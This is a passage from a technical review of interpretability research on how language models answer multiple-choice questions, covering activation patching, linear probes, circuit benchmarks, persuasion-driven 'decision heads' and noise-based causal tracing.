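| Gemma-2 2B, colours | 70% | 60% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, colours | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, ARC Easy | 26% | 1% | 95% |

On this assumption, nearly a third of the relabelled colour questions kept for Qwen would be guesses, as would almost all of the relabelled ARC Easy questions kept for it. The real share could be lower, because a model that falls back on A to D when the labels are E, Z, F and L is always wrong, so none of those answers would be kept as lucky guesses.

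Lucky guesses are more likely to lower the pointer score than the letter score. A late patch transfers a guessed letter just as well as a reasoned one, but a model that guessed F may never have represented "third". Qwen's pointer score is still almost perfect at its best layer, which suggests that Qwen guessed on few of the surviving questions or that it also chooses a position before a letter when it guesses.

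Selection also makes the sample smaller and less varied. Qwen gets all the original colour questions right, so 52% of its relabelled pairs remain, or about 26 in a test set of 50. If those are mostly questions with the correct option first, the pointer will usually predict A, and any patch that makes the model default to A will look successful. Researchers can check for this by reporting how many pairs remain for each position and each kind of counterfactual. After selection, the result applies to questions on which the model handles unfamiliar labels, and may explain little about how it fails on the rest.

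### The circuit track

The circuit track uses counterfactuals to remove components instead of to transfer a variable. A method selects a set of connections as the circuit. The benchmark then replaces the activations on all other connections with those from the counterfactual run and checks how much of the model's preference remains:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

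Each term is a difference between the logits of the two prompts' correct answers. The empty circuit has every connection replaced, so it behaves like the counterfactual run. If the full model scores +5, the empty circuit −5 and the selected circuit +3, faithfulness is (3 + 5) / (5 + 5), or 0.8.

MIB repeats this for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and summarizes the resulting curve with two metrics. CPR is the area under the curve, which is higher for circuits that do the task strongly. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that push against the correct answer. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so the best score is 0, which means the circuit matches the model at every size.

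The noun and colour changes can't serve as the counterfactual here, because they leave the correct letter at D, so the logit difference is always zero. Reordering and relabelling can both serve, but they test different circuits. With reordering, a circuit can omit the heads that carry "pink" with almost no effect on its score. With relabelling, it can also omit the heads that carry the position. Neither Arad and colleagues nor the team with the best circuit scores for Qwen specifies which change they used for multiple choice, so we can't tell from their scores alone whether the circuit had to include a pointer.

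*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined four methods for estimating how much each connection matters. Three use gradients to approximate the effect of patching each connection, and the fourth learns which connections it can remove. Averaging all four gave a CMD of 0.04 for Qwen on the colour task, compared with 0.73 for a random circuit.

The size of the improvement depends on which baseline score is used. Mondorf and colleagues report 0.05 for the best single baseline on the private test set, so their gain is 0.01. The competition report lists the same baseline at 0.08, a value that Mondorf and colleagues give for the public test set. They also say they could not reproduce the public baselines exactly.

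The same circuits can also score better on one summary and worse on the other. On the colour task with Llama, another team raised CPR from the baseline's 1.05 to 1.22, but its CMD rose from 0.14 to 0.45, which is much worse. Its circuits favoured the correct letter more strongly than the baseline's did but were less like the full model. For someone who wants to know how Llama answers the question, CMD matters more.

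## Swapping letters or swapping texts: where the choice is made

Most of the patches described so far act on the final token, but a model could choose its option many tokens earlier. Wong and colleagues therefore also examined the tokens where the options end. They studied two open models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers).

Their colour prompt begins "This object is white. What color is this object?", lists A white, B grey, C black and D brown, and ends with "Answer: (". They used 100 such questions and 2,365 four-option questions from ARC-Easy.

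### Reading the choice with a probe

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tries to read one fact from a model's activations. For a state r, it computes:

probability = σ(w · r + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher fits the direction w and the constant b to labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe does well on new questions, the fact is *decodable* from the state.

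The first probe reads the option-end token and predicts whether the model will choose the option that has just ended. Wong and colleagues trained it on the science questions rather than the colour questions, where it might have learned only to spot the repeated word. They used 90% of the science questions for training and the rest for testing. The probe was weak in early layers, improved through the middle ones and stayed strong through the last. Without retraining, it also picked out the correct colour every time in layers 12–27 of Llama and 20–35 of Qwen.

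This transfer doesn't fully remove the worry about repeated words, because the probe may measure how well an option fits the question, and a repeated word fits very well. But such a signal would still help a model answer.

The letter tokens also contain information about earlier options. In the colour task, the state at C depends on whether B was correct, and a head would need this information to find the answer by elimination.

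The second probe has four outputs, one per letter, and predicts the winning letter from a single token after the list. It reached high accuracy in the middle layers at the line break after the last option. At the tokens of "Answer: (", its accuracy stayed low until the late layers, then rose sharply.

### Shuffling the letters

The first option was always A in the training prompts, so the probe's output A could mean either the first position or the letter itself. To distinguish the two, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the texts in order, then applied the same probe without retraining. Suppose the new list is C white, A grey, D black, B brown, and white is correct. The probe will still output A if it reads the position, but C if it reads the letter.

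| Where the probe reads | Scored against the position | Scored against the new letter |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | Strong in middle layers | Poor in every layer |
| Last tokens before the answer, late layers | Poor | Close to perfect |

At the end of the list, the probe therefore picks up something other than the output letter, and near the final token it picks up the output letter. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model first selects an answer in "content space" and then binds it to a letter.

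The order of the two stages is well supported, but "content" is too broad for the first one. Shuffling the letters leaves "white" in first place, so this test cannot separate the option text from its position. The probe points to position, because its four outputs correspond to places in the list, and the correct answers to thousands of science questions share no wording that four outputs could identify. A default letter, such as A for whichever option is first, would also fit these results, as it did in Olmo.

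The model may have chosen the text "white" before it represented "first", but neither probe was designed to detect that. A probe for the colour could test for this, although it might succeed just by decoding the colour named in the question.

### Patching the ends of the options

To find out whether the model uses these signals, Wong and colleagues made two kinds of counterfactual prompt. One moves the correct letter and the other moves the correct text:

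| Option position | Original prompt | Letters exchanged | Texts exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A white | B white | A grey |
| Second | B grey | A grey | B white |
| Third | C black | C black | C black |
| Fourth | D brown | D brown | D brown |
| Correct letter | A | B | B |

The original is the source prompt, and the patch acts on the option-end tokens of the two options involved. The state from the end of "A white" can be patched into the counterfactual at the end of "B white", which matches by text, or at the end of "A grey", which matches by letter.

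Wong and colleagues copied either the whole state or only its value along the first probe's direction. With w scaled to length 1, the second kind of patch is:

patched state = r + (s_clean − s_corrupt)w

Here r is the receiving state, and s_clean and s_corrupt are the values of w · r in the source and receiving runs. The operation is the same as a one-direction DAS patch, but the direction comes from a probe trained to read the state, whereas DAS trains its direction on the effect of the patch.

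In a made-up example where each state has two numbers, w is (0.6, 0.8). The receiving state (2, 1) has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along w, and the source state (1, 8) has the value 7. The patch adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3, 4), to the receiving state.

| State | First number | Second number | Value along w | Value at right angles to w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving run | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Source run | 1 | 8 | 7 | −4 |
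| One-direction patch | 5 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Full-vector patch | 1 | 8 | 7 | −4 |

The scores below are normalised recoveries in the logit of the original answer:

| Patch | Llama, letters exchanged | Llama, texts exchanged | Qwen, letters exchanged | Qwen, texts exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, matched by text | −0.01 | −0.281 | 0.047 | −0.003 |
| One direction, matched by letter | 0.870 | 0.747 | 0.450 | 0.380 |
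| Full vector, matched by text | 1.02 | 0.702 | 0.760 | 0.713 |
| Full vector, matched by letter | 0.937 | 0.178 | 0.717 | 0.910 |

### A mark for the correct option

The one-direction patch works only when matched by letter, in both models and with both counterfactuals. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that option ends contain a simple signal coupled to the letter. But a signal that indicates only that the option is correct, and not its letter, would produce the same scores.

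The end of "white" has the mark in both runs, so matching by text replaces one high value with another, and s_clean − s_corrupt is close to zero. Matching by letter copies the high value from "white" to "grey" and the low value from "grey" to "white". This puts the mark on "grey", which has the letter A in both counterfactuals, so the model moves towards A. These scores are good evidence that the models use a correctness mark, but they do not show that the mark contains a letter.

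Llama's score of −0.281 is slightly below the zero this account predicts. The mark may be somewhat stronger on a correct option in one place than in another. If so, the patch would strengthen "white" and push the answer further towards B.

When the letters are exchanged and the patch is matched by text, each state goes to the same text in the same place, and whether that text is correct does not change. Only the labels differ, yet the full-vector patch recovers 1.02 in Llama and 0.760 in Qwen. The option ends must therefore contain information that comes from the labels and affects the answer.

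This is compatible with the second probe not finding the output letter at the end of the list. The end of each option could hold that option's label, with no token yet holding the winner's label as the output letter. A later head could then copy the letter from the marked option. In the Llama 3 family, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* describes some heads that attend to the newline after the correct option and others that attend to its letter, so a model may have both routes.

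Wong and colleagues also say that when the texts move, full-vector patching works much better if matched by text. This holds for Llama (0.702 matched by text, 0.178 by letter), but in Qwen matching by letter works better (0.910 against 0.713).

Wong and colleagues suggest that Llama's score is only 0.178 because a full state from the end of "white" clashes with its new surroundings after "grey". But matching by letter creates the same clash when the letters have been exchanged, and there the full vector recovers 0.937. The published results don't include layer numbers or the variation in scores between questions, so it is hard to tell whether a particular layer or a few unusual questions produced the low value.

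### Decodable does not mean used

Wong and colleagues then patched the part of the state that the four-way probe reads, the space spanned by its four weight vectors. This had almost no effect at the line break after the last option or at the word "Answer". The score rose sharply only at the opening bracket, the last token before the answer. It went above 1 there, which means the original answer's logit was higher after patching than in the original run.

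With exchanged letters, the lack of an effect at the line break is unsurprising, because "White" is first in both runs and copying a position pointer changes nothing. The prompts with exchanged texts do test for such a pointer, because it is "first" in the source and "second" in the receiving prompt. Copying "first" should make the model answer A, but this patch had almost no effect either.

The winning position can therefore be decoded right after the last option, but there is no direct evidence that the model uses the copy at that token. The final token may instead read the marks at the end of each option, which this patch leaves unchanged. That would fit the earlier result that moving a mark changes the answer. On this account, the model evaluates each option as it processes the list and combines the results at the final token. Alternatively, the model may use the pointer at the line break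 but store it in directions that the probe missed.

Wong and colleagues warn that a probe can detect something that only correlates with, or results from, what the model uses. They also caution against comparing the two kinds of patch too directly, since one changes a single direction and the other changes several.

Marks at the end of each option cannot be enough to answer every question. The same LessWrong post gives the example of a question about which of two hands would win at rock-paper-scissors. If the first option is "rock", the right mark at its end depends on whether the second option is "paper" or "scissors", which the model hasn't read yet. The author accepts that a model could still use marks when the question allows it, perhaps to support another mechanism.

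### Patches that create their own pathway

Even when a patch along one direction changes the answer, the model may not normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network. It turns an input x into three numbers, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and computes:

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so it is *dormant*. Only h₃ carries the signal. The table shows patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

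| What the patch copies | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the two runs differ along the chosen direction only because h₁ differs. The patch spreads that difference over h₁ and h₂, so h₂ takes a value it never has in a normal run. The output changes to 5, as it would if the patch had found where the network stores its input.

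Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small on the sentences about John and Mary. They used DAS to learn a direction for which name comes first, once in the layer 8 MLP's internal activations and once in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP turns 3,072 internal values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions in its internal activations have no effect on its output.

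Each score is the percentage of the logit difference between the two names that the patch removed. A score above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Patch | MLP at layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

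For the residual stream, "disconnected" means only that three important name-copying heads do not read that part, so it can still have a small effect. Removing the disconnected part leaves most of the residual-stream direction's effect intact but eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect.

In the MLP, the disconnected part of the direction separates the two name orders more clearly than the rest does, so a probe could read the order from it accurately, even though this part cannot affect the output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

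### The replies

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the group behind DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that there is no reason to expect the activations from real inputs to avoid directions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will often have a disconnected part.

Their example is h₃, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the right answer in the tiny network. Removing the disconnected part of h₃ leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, so h₃ would also count as an illusion by that test.

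However, the calculation leaves the vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as in an ordinary patch along a direction, the output is 5 again. Rescaling also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both rescaled vectors point along it. The example therefore shows that the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in a network this small, not that it wrongly rejects good ones. In GPT-2's MLP, 768 directions can affect the output, so the comparison is more informative.

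Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The direction that removed 46.7% of the logit difference changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. The logit difference can fall by about half without changing the answer, for example when only two names compete and the probability of the right one falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three with effects this large could together change the answer.

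Makelov and colleagues also ran an experiment on facts, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, and trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction could simply learn to produce the source's answer for that one pair. The experiment on names is less open to this criticism, because it tested the direction on new names and sentence templates.

The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. In Wu and colleagues' own tests on GPT-2, a direction in the residual stream at layer 8 produced the predicted name in 70% of cases, compared with 4% for the MLP. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset, and that patching the residual stream is safer.

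### Comparing one direction with the whole state

The option-end patches avoid two of these risks. The probe was trained to read the state, so its training did not reward changing the output. The patches also act on the residual stream, which is safer because everything earlier layers have written at a token passes through it. At an option end this protects only partly, because information can also reach the final token from the option's letter or its text.

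Another check is to compare the one-direction patch with the full-vector patch at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if a state is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching the parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest of the state has the opposite effect. The larger effect doesn't mean the part represents the variable more cleanly.

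Tanyel and Ayvaz also show that training for a large effect tends to select such parts. For example, in an earlier study of sentiment, a trained DAS direction scored 109.8%, while copying the whole state scored exactly 100%. When they trained DAS to match the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

Three of the four letter-matched comparisons by Wong and colleagues show no sign of this problem, since the one-direction patch has a smaller effect than the full vector. The exception is Llama with exchanged texts, where one direction recovers 0.747 and the full vector recovers 0.178. If the effects add up, the rest of the state contributes 0.178 − 0.747, or about −0.57. The probe's training did not use the model's output, so it cannot have selected for the one direction's excess over the full vector.

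Patching the rest of the state on its own would help explain the exception. A score near −0.57 would mean that the rest of the state pushes Llama towards the counterfactual answer. A score near zero would suggest that the effects of the separate patches don't sum to the effect of the full-vector patch here, perhaps because the full-vector patch puts Llama in a state that no normal prompt produces.

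## Changing the question or its context while the options stay fixed

Reordering or relabelling the options doesn't change the question, so it reveals little about the components that recall the answer. Detecting those components requires two prompts with identical lists of options but different questions, or different information about the question.

### A new subject with the same list of answers

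*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses a pair of this kind, with one prompt about Rome and one about Paris. The Rome prompt receives the patch, and both prompts list the same options: France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt and "unknown". The model answers with the country's name, so it has to recall a fact and pick from a list, but it doesn't have to link an option to a letter.

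If the subject changes, the model has to recall a different country in each run, so the components that recall it should have different activations. Changing the colour in the salmon question wouldn't have the same effect, because that prompt states the answer.

The researchers patched Llama 3.1 8B in blocks of eight layers and Qwen3 8B in blocks of nine. At one token, they averaged the source run's states over the block, wrote the average into every layer of the block in the receiving run, and recorded whether the most likely answer changed. The table gives the share of sampled patches that changed Llama's answer:

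| Patched token | Layers 0–7 | Layers 8–15 | Layers 16–23 | Layers 24–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the subject ("Rome") | 92% | 82% | 74% | 36% |
| Relation ("is the capital of") | 53% | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Original answer in the list ("Italy") | 70% | 96% | 50% | 11% |
| Other options in the list | 24% | 21% | 33% | 10% |

These shares overstate how often a patch changes the answer. Most patches in the full data had no effect, but the researchers sampled roughly equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers because they wanted to train models to predict the results of patches. The table leaves out the new answer, "France", because all 1,339 sampled patches there changed the output. A 100% share in every block may mean that the researchers used the result of the patch to assign tokens to that category.

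With those reservations, the pattern is plausible. Patches at the subject work best in the first eight layers, and patches at "Italy" in the next eight. The list comes after the subject, so the state at "Italy" can contain information about whether Italy fits the question. Copying that state from the Paris run would then remove the information that Italy is correct, which is similar to the information that Wong and colleagues moved between the ends of options.

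However, the pair can't separate recall from selection. An early patch at "Rome" effectively changes the question to one about Paris, and the model then recalls the country and selects an option again. A later patch produces "France" whether it carries the recalled country or the model's choice from the list.

Two further pairs would help. The last one below borrows a word-matching task from the author of the LessWrong post about correctness marks:

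| What changes between the prompts | Model recalls a fact | Model selects from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Rome or Paris, with the list of countries | Yes | Yes |
| Rome or Paris, without the list | Yes | No |
| "Which option is the word Italy?" or "France?", with the list | No | Yes |

A component that has an effect with the first two pairs but not the third is a good candidate for involvement in recall. One that has an effect with the first and third but not the second probably takes part in selection.

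### A persuasive passage before the options

In their study of persuasion, Sun and colleagues kept the question and the options fixed and changed what the user says between them. The user has no preferred answer in the clean prompt and argues for a particular wrong option in the persuasive prompt. For one question, the right answer is Ferdinand Magellan and the user praises Christopher Columbus as a skilled navigator. Each of the 489 questions has nine persuasive passages, which appeal to logic, credibility or emotion.

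For patching, the team kept questions that all four models answered correctly without persuasion, and passages that moved the model to the intended wrong option. The winning option also had to lead by at least 10 percentage points in both the clean and persuaded runs. The number of remaining pairs ranged from 142 for Gemma to 483 for Olmo. They then copied each head's output at the final token from the clean run into the persuaded run, one head at a time, and measured the rise in the probability of the correct letter.

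| Model | Accuracy without persuasion | Correct answers lost to persuasion | Strongest head | Gain from copying its output | Gain from copying only its attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.8% | 46.7% | Layer 17, head 24 | 47.3 points | 42.1 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.5% | 34.0% | Layer 29, head 11 | 65.7 points | 56.9 points |
| Olmo 2 7B | 48.1% | 63.4% | Layer 18, head 19 | 36.4 points | 27.1 points |
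| Qwen3 4B | 57.1% | 53.9% | Layer 24, head 31 | 36.1 points | 28.2 points |

The effect is very concentrated. In Llama, patching the next best head gained only 12.0 points. Qwen has a second strong head in the same layer, and patching the two together gained 79.7 points. Sun and colleagues call these five heads *decision heads*.

From the final token, decision heads attend mainly to the content of the options, especially the option-end tokens. The last column of the table shows a narrower patch, which copies the head's attention pattern over the option list but keeps the values from the persuaded run. This patch recovers most of the gain, so persuasion works largely by shifting the head's attention to the wrong option.

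To find what directs the attention, the team approximated each head's attention scores with one direction for the query and one for the keys:

score of a token ≈ query term × constant × key term of that token

The query term is the same for every option and was positive in every prompt tested. It can sharpen or flatten the head's attention, but only the key terms determine which option gets the most. When the key term was raised at the end of each option in turn, Llama chose that option in 56% of cases and Qwen in up to 90%, where a change with no effect would give 25%. Changes in random directions gave about 25%. Only 75–80% of the approximation's three most attended tokens matched those in the real model.

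The heads' outputs form four clusters, one per option. As with Chinchilla's keys, three dimensions capture most of the variation. In Llama, copying only these three dimensions gained 50.4 points, slightly more than copying the whole output in the same test. Copying only the remaining dimensions lost 0.4 points.

Sun and colleagues say the head copies the option's identity. Because their labels are always A to D in alphabetical order, "identity" could mean the letter or the position. Shuffling the letters would separate the two.

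The team also traced the key term back to earlier heads that read the passage. They made control prompts by replacing the promoted answer's name with a phrase such as "a person", and patched eight earlier heads together at the option tokens. In Llama, patching from the persuasive run into the control closed 72% of the gap in the correct answer's probability, and patching in the opposite direction closed 46%. In Gemma, the figures were 12% and 63%. Gemma's heads therefore seem important for sustaining the persuasion but unable to create much of it alone, as we would expect if another component also has to carry the wrong signal.

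### Heads that read letters and heads that read options

Sun and colleagues liken decision heads to Chinchilla's content gatherers and contrast them with its correct letter heads, which read the letters. This contrast may not mean that newer models answer multiple-choice questions differently.

Much of the contrast may come from how each team searched. The Chinchilla team ranked components by their direct effect on the letters, which favours heads that write the output. Sun and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of a patch on the final probability, which includes what later heads do with the patched signal. Chinchilla's strongest content gatherer had a small direct effect but a very large total effect. The two kinds of head could perform successive steps in the same model.

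Newer models, including the Llama 3 models in the LessWrong post, do have heads that attend to labels. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports label-copying heads in models that process both images and text. Accuracy was higher with the sets of labels that these heads attended to more decisively, and heads selected on one dataset showed the same relationship on another. The analysis tracked attention only to the labels, so it can't rule out decision heads in those models.

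The finding that persuasion acts through the keys may depend on the position of the persuasive passage in the prompt. The passage comes before the options, so the model can change the states at the option tokens in response to it. If the passage came after the options, those states would be identical in the clean and persuaded runs, and so would the keys. Persuasion would then have to act on the query or on some later step.

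In an experiment in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, a harmful context acted on the query side, keeping the heads that normally select an answer from attending to the correct option. The researchers traced this to one feature associated with refusing requests, and suppressing it brought accuracy back to 93%. So two contexts can misdirect similar heads in different ways.

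Decision heads also respond to legitimate evidence. Sun and colleagues tested them on BBQ, a set of three-option questions about social bias. In the receiving prompt, the context is too vague to answer the question, so the correct option is that the answer cannot be determined. The source prompt adds a detail that supports one of the other two options. Patching the decision heads switched the answer to the supported option in 44.6% of 500 pairs for Llama, 47.4% for Gemma, and 40.4% for Olmo. This effect was the largest of any head in Llama and Gemma, and the second largest in Olmo.

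In Qwen, the better of the two heads switched only 6.0% of answers. It cut the supported option's deficit from 22.8 to 11.5 logits, but that still left "cannot be determined" well ahead. Counting only changed answers would have made this head look almost irrelevant.

### Putting the question after the options

The LessWrong author argues that correctness marks aren't the only mechanism, because a model can't mark the right option before it has read the question and every relevant detail.

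When two prompts have the same options first and then different questions, the state at any option token is identical in both runs at every layer. Copying that state from one run into the other therefore changes nothing, so whatever distinguishes the answers must enter at the question or later.

The author did not patch between such prompts. Their evidence is that the heads with the largest direct effects are the same in both formats, for three combinations of model and task:

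| Model | Task |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Easy science questions |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Vocabulary questions |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Finding a given word among the options |

For each format, the author listed enough heads to account for 80% of the direct effect, and the two lists shared almost all their heads.

All the models come from one family, and the author concedes that the direct effects could look the same whether or not a model uses marks.

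The choice of models weakens the evidence further. The author compared only models and tasks with at least 90% accuracy in both formats, and describes the loss from putting the options first as pretty small. But on the easy science questions, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 55.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 98.0% to 85.6% for the 70B base model. The models that lose the most accuracy with the options first are also the most likely to depend on marks, and the 90% rule excludes them. On one task, though, putting the options first raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy from 41.8% to 74.8%.

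The same head can also select an option in two ways. When the question comes first, the key at the correct option can already mark it as correct, so the query only has to match that mark. When the options come first, the keys hold only the options' content, so the query has to specify which content to match. Both methods could produce the same direct effect on the letter.

Sun and colleagues' formula for the decision heads can't explain how models answer under the second method, which puts the options before the question. In the formula, a head attends most to the option with the largest key term, whatever the query. When the options come first, their key terms can't depend on the question, so the head would favour the same option for every question about that list. Some models answer such prompts well, so either their decision heads use other parts of the query or the choice reaches the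 final token by another route. Running the persuasion team's analysis on options-first prompts would show which.

### Giving the options information they could not read

*Lost in the Prompt Order* offers more direct evidence that models use what the option tokens have read. It does not test the LessWrong argument itself, because the question always comes before the options and only the reading passage moves. The researchers tested 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four reading tests:

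| Prompt or intervention | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.3% |
| Same order, with options blocked from attending to the passage | 42.5% |
| Question, options, passage | 54.5% |
| Same order, with option states patched from the first prompt | 60.5% |
| Same order, with the options repeated after the passage | 62.8% |

The models did about as well with the passage last as with no passage. The researchers ran each question in both orders and copied the option tokens' states in the middle and later layers from the passage-first run into the passage-last run. Both prompts have the same correct answer, so the researchers measured accuracy instead of a logit difference. The patch closed about 40% of the accuracy gap between the two orders.

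The option states must therefore contain something useful that the final token doesn't fully recover from the passage. It could be a correctness mark, but the patch copies whole states, which may also contain details of the passage. A patch along a correctness direction, like the one Wong and colleagues used, could help distinguish these possibilities.

The blocking result is harder to interpret. Blocking leaves accuracy 12 points below that of the passage-last prompt, where the options can't attend to the passage either, so missing passage information at the options can't explain the extra loss. Blocking attention may put the models in an unfamiliar state, or the models may rely more on the options when the passage comes first.

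Some models do not have this restriction. *GLiDE* (2026) describes a model adapted for choosing among options, in which every token can attend to the whole prompt. The state at option A can then depend on options B to D and on a question that follows them. The change required more training, and the model can no longer generate text. The LessWrong argument would not apply to such a model, and patching an option token could have an effect even if the prompts differ only after that token.

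### Whether a persuaded model still has the answer

If patching in a decision head's clean output restores the correct letter, that choice came from the clean run, so the result doesn't show that the persuaded run still contained it. Copying only the attention pattern is a better test, because the head then reads the option's identity from the persuaded run. If this restores the correct letter, it shows that the option was still available to copy, but not that the model still had any sign that it was correct, because incorrect options have identities too.

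Sun and colleagues trained probes on persuaded prompts to distinguish tokens of the correct option from tokens of the promoted one. On new questions, the probes were right 81–90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers left out the other two options, so a probe could succeed just by detecting which option the user had promoted.

An attempt to repair the heads gives better evidence. The team trained a small correction to the keys of the decision heads and left the rest of the model unchanged. They then measured accuracy under persuasion on new questions:

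| Model | Before correction | After correction | Net share of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.7% | 75.1% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67.6% | 79.9% | 38% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 48.8% | 90.1% | 81% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.4% | 75.1% | 48% |

The last column is the gain divided by the original error rate. If the correction only steered a model away from the promoted option, and the model then picked at random among the other three, about a third of the errors caused by persuasion would be repaired. Olmo repaired far more than that, and a correction this small is unlikely to have supplied the answers to new questions, so Olmo must usually have kept some information that favoured the correct option over the others. The other three results are closer to a third and could include many lucky guesses.

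A model can lose the right letter through misdirected attention while information about the right answer survives elsewhere. Finding that information requires a pair of prompts that differ in what the model has to recall. Such a pair would be easier to interpret if the options came first, because changing the question could not then alter any option state. A sweep over the question's tokens would also catch the recalled fact before the model matches it to an option. The model would have to answer well in that format, which seems to favour larger models on the easy science questions.

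## Adding noise or averages instead of using a second prompt

Matched prompts about Rome and Paris are easy to write, but many exam questions have no counterpart of the same length that the model also answers correctly. Instead of using a second prompt, researchers can corrupt the first one with random noise, or replace a component's output with an average or another fixed value.

### Noise on the subject of a fact

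*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the noise method, called causal tracing, to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as when it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The method is an ordinary restoring patch, except that the corrupted run uses the same prompt with random values added to the embedding (the input vector) of every token in the subject, here the Space Needle.

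The random values come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings in a sample of text. Meng and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten draws of noise for each prompt.

Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, at layer 15, raised it by 8.7 percentage points according to the main text, but by only 6.5 points, to 15.0%, according to the appendix. By either figure, restoring this one state out of hundreds recovered between a third and a half of the loss. At the same token, restoring ten consecutive MLP outputs raised the probability by 6.6 points, while restoring ten attention outputs raised it by 1.6. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject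 as the model processes its last token.

Noise can also reveal components that a matched prompt would miss. Replacing the Space Needle with the Eiffel Tower preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, whereas noise damages it.

### Noise on the salmon prompt

No published study appears to use embedding noise to locate components on lettered multiple-choice prompts. The claims below are inferred from the chain of text, position and letter, and from results on other tasks.

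A researcher could add noise to the colour in the question, to the option texts or to the letters. Suppose the researcher then restores one clean state at the final token. The table shows whether the model should return to its original answer, D:

| Tokens with noise | What the model loses | Site holds "pink" | Site holds "fourth" | Site holds "D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour in the question | Which colour to look for | Yes | Yes | Yes |
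| All four option texts | Where each colour is | No | Yes | Yes |
| All four letters | How each place is labelled | No | No | Yes |

Using all three kinds of noise could therefore separate text, position and letter in principle. But if patching a site fails to recover the original answer, the site might hold something else, or the noise might have damaged the heads that would have used what it holds. With a matched prompt, each hypothesis can predict a different wrong letter, which is much less likely to appear by accident than a failure to recover.

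The noise may also remove less information than the researcher intends. If it affects only the "pink" in the question, the model may have learned in training that salmon is pink. If it affects only the fourth option, the other three don't match, and the model can choose D by elimination. Noise on the letters may do little because the fourth label in a list is nearly always D. Unfamiliar letters such as E, Z, F and L would prevent that guess, although small models perform badly with them.

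None of these changes points to a specific rival answer, so there is no obvious second letter to use in a logit difference. A researcher can use the probability of D, or compare D's logit with the average logit of the four letters, as the Chinchilla team did. Both measures depend on how the model answers when it can't distinguish the options. If the model then favours A, the probability of A falls little on questions where A is correct, so patching has little to restore.

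The nearest published test is in Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria's *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024). They asked the chat version of Gemma-2 2B to judge whether a statement was illogical, a task with two possible answers. Replacing a few words to make an illogical statement logical swapped the probabilities of the two answers, while adding noise instead made them about equally likely.

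Yeo and colleagues take this as a sign that noise damages the model's understanding of the task. The result also fits another explanation, since a model that understands the task perfectly should still be undecided if noise hides the words that settle the answer. They did not use noise to locate components, and their main experiments, which included lettered questions, used word replacement.

### The comparison with token replacement

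Zhang and Nanda were the first to systematically compare noise with token replacement, which swaps key words for related ones with the same number of tokens. With both methods, they patched clean activations into the corrupted run. They counted an attention head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

| Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | GPT-2 XL | Peak effect of MLPs 2 to 5 times higher with noise |
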